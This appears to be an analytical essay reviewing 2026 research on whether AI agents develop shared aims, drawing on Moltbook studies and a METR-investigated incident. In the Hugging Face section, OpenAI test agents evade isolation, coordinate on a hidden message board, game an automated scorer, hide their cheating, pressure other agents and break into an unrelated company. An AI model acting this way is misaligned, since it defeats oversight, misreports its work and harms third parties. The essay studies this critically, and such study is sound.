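Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify which agents were acting on their own from the times they posted. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who steps in will make them less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

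Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between. Li also looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention. Three of these agents posted irregularly, one was in between, and two were unclassified. Li concludes that people were behind most of the famous episodes.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If Li had picked four agents at random from those he classified, there would have been about a 50% chance that none of them was autonomous (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). An agent might also post irregularly because it only sometimes finds something worth posting. Timing doesn't show where an agent's aims came from, either. If an owner gave an agent a hostile personality and left it to post every four hours, Li would count it as autonomous.

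A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the agents' posts.

The manifestos were rare, which is the simplest reason not to see them as a common purpose. Anti-human posts made up 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.06% after it. Activity that looked widespread could also come from a few accounts. In the early data, four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, and when they commented on the same post, they typically did so within seconds of each other. Li thinks one person was running them, although their comments were unusually varied.

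### Whether the agents influenced each other

Even if owners started the famous episodes, agents might still have picked up aims from one another. Li, Li and Zhou looked for "AI socialization", which they define as a change in an agent's visible behavior caused by prolonged contact with other agents in an AI-only society. Changes that would have happened anyway, or that came from outside, don't count.

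The researchers used software that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings. The average post soon became almost the same from day to day, but individual posts remained very different from each other. An average can be stable without any agreement. For example, if half of each day's posts are about chess and half are about cookery, the average stays the same even if the agents writing about chess never start writing about cookery.

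They then tested whether agents adapted to the community and whether the community settled on leaders:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents move towards the average post? | Compare the first and second halves of each agent's posts | As likely to move away as towards it |
| Do they write more like their own popular posts? | Compare each set of ten posts with the next ten | No more than if votes were random |
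| Do they write more like posts they comment on? | Compare the 20 posts before a comment with the 20 after | Little different from posts they hadn't commented on |
| Do the same agents stay influential? | Rank agents each day by the comments they receive, giving more weight to comments from influential agents | The top agents kept changing |
| Do agents agree on who is influential? | Publish 45 posts asking for recommendations | Only one post received valid recommendations, and these differed |

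In the test of popularity, the researchers measured whether an agent's posts moved closer in meaning to its most popular posts and further from its least popular ones. Suppose that an agent's last ten posts are on average 0.30 from each group, where 0 means identical in meaning. If its next ten are 0.25 from the popular posts and 0.36 from the unpopular ones, it has moved 0.05 closer to the first group and 0.06 further from the second, for a score of 0.11. To separate influence from chance, the researchers shuffled the votes among the posts and calculated the scores again. If agents were learning from votes, the real scores should have been higher than the shuffled ones, but both were centred on zero and almost completely overlapped.

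This is good evidence that votes did not change what the agents wrote about. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because an agent could adopt a new goal and still write about the same topics. The study covered less than two weeks, and some accounts were probably not reading anything. Two of the accounts that Ning Li identified as part of the comment flood wrote about 18% of all the comments in these data.

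Influence may also look more stable when measured by followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that a few "hub" agents had most of the followers. This is compatible with daily changes in which agents are at the top, because an agent can keep its followers long after others stop commenting on its posts.

### A study that found more influence

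In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied about 148,000 agents over a longer period, until the end of February. Unlike the previous study, they concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards and develop norms, as people do.

Their evidence on rewards does not include a comparison with shuffled votes. Among the most popular agents, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted post, compared with about 35% among less popular agents. Success might have encouraged the popular agents to post more, but agents that keep posting also have more chances to become popular.

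Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their profile description after their most upvoted post than before it. But they found that agents drift away from their descriptions during their first week anyway, so a comparison before and after any date would tend to show a drop. New agents may introduce themselves first and then move on to other subjects. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the drift as a move towards the behaviour in models' training data, which would be an effect of shared training. But a drop in similarity to the profile does not show what the posts became more like.

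The evidence on norms is better. Feng and colleagues looked at 189 communities and found recurring kinds of post in 130 of them. They also studied a flood of posts for creating a digital token. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 such posts, 96% of that day's total. In communities that had nothing to do with tokens, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of which complained about it. Some of the complaints came from communities that the flood had not reached.

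These agents were reacting to what other agents did, but they may not have learned to dislike spam on Moltbook, since language models' training data includes many complaints about it. The flood of token posts is the clearest case of Moltbook agents doing the same thing in large numbers. Such posts made up 57% of the posts in the dataset, and the agents' owners presumably hoped to make money from them, so it is hard to see the flood as a common purpose that the agents reached by talking to each other.

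### How communities can converge without anyone changing

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 42 communities using data covering the 100 days up to 6 May. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight. Differences in vocabulary between communities grew by about a third.

But agents that stayed in a community for a long time didn't significantly change how they wrote. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined, and those that fitted in remained active for longer. A community could therefore develop a distinct style through who joined and who stayed, even if no agent changed how it wrote. A community with a common purpose might likewise form because owners had given its members similar instructions.

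Posts that fitted their community tended to get higher scores, which may help keep the agents that write them active. But Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof that observation alone generally cannot distinguish influence from the tendency of similar individuals to group together. If two agents in the same community start writing about the same thing, one may have copied the other, or both may have had the same reason to write about it.

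Memory also matters, because an agent that forgets a conversation can't be changed by it for long. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having memory, while Li, Han and colleagues think the agents lack explicit memory of their own past. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that some owners let agents edit their own personality files, which can make changes last, and that there are documented cases of such agents drifting or becoming hostile. Temporary influence can matter too. *Got a Secret?* argues that exposure to a community's norms can affect an agent that hasn't adopted them. An agent surrounded by others that reveal their users' secrets might reveal its own user's secrets, then stop when it goes elsewhere.

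### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in a very different setting did adopt a common aim. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of them and meant to isolate them from each other, but many found a way to communicate. A large group then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research and published the main account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

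According to METR, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, those 700 would be about 3.5% of the total.

The agents' common aim came from the test. Each had to break into a program using one particular weakness, but the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs couldn't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them, so they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators,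 says in a short summary with the same title that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access and equipment the group could share.

At first the agents mostly had same-type goals, since each wanted to pass its own test. A method of cheating that worked on every task would help them all, so they had a reason to cooperate. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have had no reason to do this. METR reports that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

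The sacrifices may have been smaller than they sound. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left, and pressured some by pointing out that they were already disqualified. Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not examine whether this training explained the agents' behaviour.

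### Why the aim was not survival

Survival does not appear among the main motives in either account. Some agents ended their own runs to help the group. Others tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence of cheating, even though it would also have wiped part of their own memory. These agents gave up some of their own survival for the sake of the test if an agent's "self" is a single run with its memories, but they gave up nothing if it is the underlying model, which would still exist after the run ended.

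The agents did not aim to harm humanity either. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also showed little concern for the people affected, attacking a company that had nothing to do with their tasks because it might have useful information. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect something similar from an agent with almost any goal, if it found that breaking into other computers would help. The case supports the idea that agents can seek access and resources to complete a task, but it doesn't show that they would want to continue once the task was over.

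We should be cautious about reading motives from these records. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was examining, so it may have made the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced them.

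### Common training, a common task and influence

There are three main ways in which AI agents could come to have the same aim. Their developers might have trained them on similar material or rewarded similar behaviour, which could also explain utility convergence. They might have the same task. Or they might influence each other, as agents in simulations do when they settle on a word. To find out which is responsible, we can ask what would happen if we changed the agents' situation:

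| Change | Aim comes from training | Aim comes from the task | Aim comes from influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't communicate | It still appears | It still appears | It disappears |
| Agents get unrelated tasks | It still appears | It disappears | It may still spread |
| Agents run on differently trained models | It disappears | It still appears | It may still spread |

In the Hugging Face case, none of these things varied much. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all taking the same test and could read the same messages.

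The order of events gives some evidence of how much the agents influenced one another. Many were already trying to cheat when they discovered the board, so their wish to cheat did not depend on other agents' influence. The decision to attack Hugging Face probably did, because hundreds of agents abandoned other projects for it within hours of one agent sharing a way in. It is harder to say what training contributed. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, which suggests that the tendency to seek each other out is not unique to OpenAI's models. But different companies may train their agents in similar ways.

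OpenAI also found most of the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for agents that had used the board. Without transcripts from the other agents, we can't compare agents that read the messages with agents that had equally impossible tasks but didn't read them. The agents on the board may already have been the most determined to cheat, just as newcomers on Moltbook already resembled the communities they joined.

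Moltbook's agents, by contrast, run on various models, have different instructions and mostly have no common task, but they can all read each other's posts. Researchers have found that these agents have little lasting influence on one another. Influence may therefore spread more easily among agents that face the same problem, since one agent's discovery is useful to the others. Two cases can't establish this, especially since the test agents worked on one problem for days, while most Moltbook agents checked the site every few hours.

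Only an experiment could properly separate the three sources. Researchers could give the same task to several differently trained models and decide at random which agents can communicate. They could then give the agents a new task and see which aims remained.

The source of a common aim affects how long it is likely to last. Suppose a thousand agents are watching hospital records for signs of a new epidemic. Their common aim helps humanity survive. If it comes only from their task, they will drop it when their owner assigns them to selling insurance. If it comes from their training, they may still care about the epidemic. If it comes from each other, it may last only as long as they keep talking.
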